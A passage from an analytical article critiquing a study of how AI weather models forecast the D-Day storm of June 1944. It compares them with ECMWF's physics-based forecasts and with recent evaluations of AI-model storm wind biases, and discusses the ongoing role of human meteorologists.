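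The computer forecast that started on 3 June showed the storm on 5 June correctly but made 6 June look doubtful. That evening, Stagg also warned against 5 June and thought the weather might not improve until 7 June. The next day's computer forecast was better for 6 June, and so was Stagg's. With a modern physics-based model, the commanders might have changed their minds in much the same way.

For 6 June, ECMWF's 36-hour and 60-hour forecasts seem to have been better than the AI ones. This is hard to reconcile with the opening claim in the university's announcement that "today's best weather computers would still have struggled". The study tested AI forecasts, whereas ECMWF got good results for the Channel with a physics-based system from 2012–13. Adrian Simmons worked on both studies, so the AI study's team certainly knew of those results. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the university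 doesn't say how far ahead the AI forecasts were made. If they started three or four days before 6 June, their errors would be less surprising.

ECMWF's model also did well on the storm of 19 to 22 June, which all three of Stagg's teams missed. Forecasts made one to four days ahead showed the storm's essential development, although they tended to underestimate the pressure differences. If Eisenhower had postponed the landing until 19 June, a modern forecast could have prevented a disaster. The university mentions no AI forecast for this storm, which would be an obvious second test.

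About 25 years after D-Day, Stagg wrote that advances in forecasting since then would not have changed his advice, because there was still too little information from the North Atlantic for reliable forecasts beyond 24 hours. He also thought the atmosphere was inherently unpredictable after a day or two. But ECMWF's forecasts from the 1944 observations captured the main weather systems for at least 48 hours, so he was too pessimistic about how useful those observations could be.

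### Is the comparison with 1944 fair?

Both sets of modern forecasts probably drew on weather readings taken after their start times, an advantage that Stagg's teams lacked. ECMWF's forecasts started from analyses that used readings from up to 9 hours after a 00 UTC start and up to 21 hours after a 12 UTC start. If the AI forecasts started from ERA5, they used readings from up to 9 hours after either start time.

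Nine hours is a long time in this weather. The cold front of 4 June was moving at 30 knots, so it would have covered

$$30\times9=270\ \text{nautical miles}$$

or 500 kilometres. One way to allow for this is to measure from the last reading instead of the official start. ECMWF's 60-hour forecasts then become 51-hour forecasts, which is still a useful length.

The modern forecasts could also use ships' logs that never reached Stagg, but ECMWF's forecasts lacked many of the balloon and aircraft readings over Europe that his teams had. ECMWF doesn't know exactly which observations his teams had, so it is unclear who had the better data overall.

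The AI study may also have used ERA5 at every stage. If the model was trained on ERA5, started from it and was then compared with it, an error in ERA5 could go unnoticed. This is most worrying for cloud. But witnesses also reported plenty of cloud on the morning of 6 June, so the finding that the AI sky was too clear is probably right.

Most importantly, one storm can't show how good a model usually is. The D-Day storm is also an unusual choice because it is famous partly for being hard to forecast. The researchers could use ERA5 to run the same model from more than 3,600 starting dates in the 1940s and see how often its forecasts were wrong. They could also run a physics-based model from the same starting data for D-Day. If that model also sent the storm towards Norway, the error probably came more from the data than from the AI model.

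### How do AI models do with modern storms?

The evidence on average skill is much better for recent winters. *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on 1,008 depressions between October 2023 and March 2024. The AI models predicted the storms' tracks about as well as ECMWF's physics-based model up to ten days ahead, and two of them, including AIFS, did better between days 4 and 8.

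Four of the seven models showed almost no bias in how fast they moved storms in the first week. The other three moved them too slowly from day 4. Moving the D-Day storm away too fast is therefore not a typical error for these models, so a one-off error or a problem with the starting data is more likely.

The wind results were worse. All seven models underestimated the strongest winds, even six hours ahead, while ECMWF's physics-based model had no such bias. Part of the shortfall came from comparing the AI models with an analysis on a much finer grid. But against ERA5, which has a similar grid to theirs, the better models were still 1 to 1.5 metres per second too low. Dacre and colleagues concluded that forecasters should not use such models to issue wind warnings.

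A bias of this size could change the 30 per cent figure substantially. If the winds in the 50 forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, a 30 per cent chance of exceeding the limit means that the limit is about 1.05 metres per second above the average. If every forecast is 1 metre per second too low, correcting them raises the average to about 0.05 metres per second below the limit, and the chance of exceeding it rises to 49 per cent.

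This is only an illustration, because Dacre and colleagues measured the strongest wind near the centre of each storm, mostly in winter, while on 6 June the Channel was some way from the centre of a summer storm. Their models also produced single forecasts, which are more prone to blurring. An ensemble model might have a smaller bias.

An earlier case study, *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues, 2024), found the same weakness in forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which hit the Channel coasts in November 2023. Two days ahead, four early AI models predicted the storm's track and central pressure well, but gave peak winds of only 25 to 26 metres per second, compared with 30 in ERA5 and 34 in ECMWF's finer analysis. Forecasts made with ERA5's own physics-based system did not have this bias, so ERA5's coarse grid doesn't explain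 it.

Hewitt, Volonté and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the forecast skill of machine-learning weather prediction models*, compared eight AI models on six damaging British storms from the same winter. The models generally predicted the strongest winds well when a broad stream of air caused them, but underestimated them when a narrower feature did. A version of one model with a finer grid did no better. Every type of model had difficulty with Storm Henk. The physics-based models predicted Storm Isha well, but the AI models did worse on it than on any other storm.

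The north-westerly wind on D-Day came from a broad pattern with low pressure over the North Sea. AI models should forecast this kind of wind well if they put the depression in the right place. The error in the depression's track therefore probably did more than blurring to make the forecast for 6 June too calm.

AI forecasting has also improved since some of these models came out. ECMWF reports that AIFS ENS beats leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 per cent. But it works on a 31-kilometre grid, compared with 9 kilometres for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and it still needs physics-based data assimilation for its starting conditions. An AI model of this kind could not have replaced the whole forecasting system in 1944, even if Stagg had had a computer to run it.

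### Are trained forecasters still critical?

Charlton-Perez concluded that having a trained meteorologist to interpret the forecasts "remains just as critical today as it was for the D-Day landings". This may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the study's results as the university describes them. To test it, researchers would need to compare unadjusted AI forecasts with ones that meteorologists had adjusted, over many storms.

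Stagg's wind forecast for 6 June 1944 was about right, but his forecasters made the same mistake about the depression as the AI and later failed to predict the storm of 19 June.

A good forecaster could have made the AI forecast more useful by pointing out that 15 of the 50 versions were too windy for the operation and that such models often underestimate strong winds. Software could also do some of this, by reporting the percentage and correcting the known bias. It is harder to automate the discussion of what a 30 per cent risk means for an operation with a fixed tide, ships already at sea and a secret to keep.

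Forecasting organisations still rely on people. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* predicts that expert meteorologists will continue to fine-tune the details of forecasts. Hewitt and colleagues consider current AI models unsuitable as the main tool for forecasting dangerous windstorms in Britain, but think they could produce ensembles quickly and with little computing power, for use alongside physics-based forecasts.

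"Just as critical" is still probably too strong. In 1944 there was no forecast until meteorologists had drawn the charts and argued over them, whereas a computer can now produce a correct forecast for 5 June before any meteorologist looks at it.
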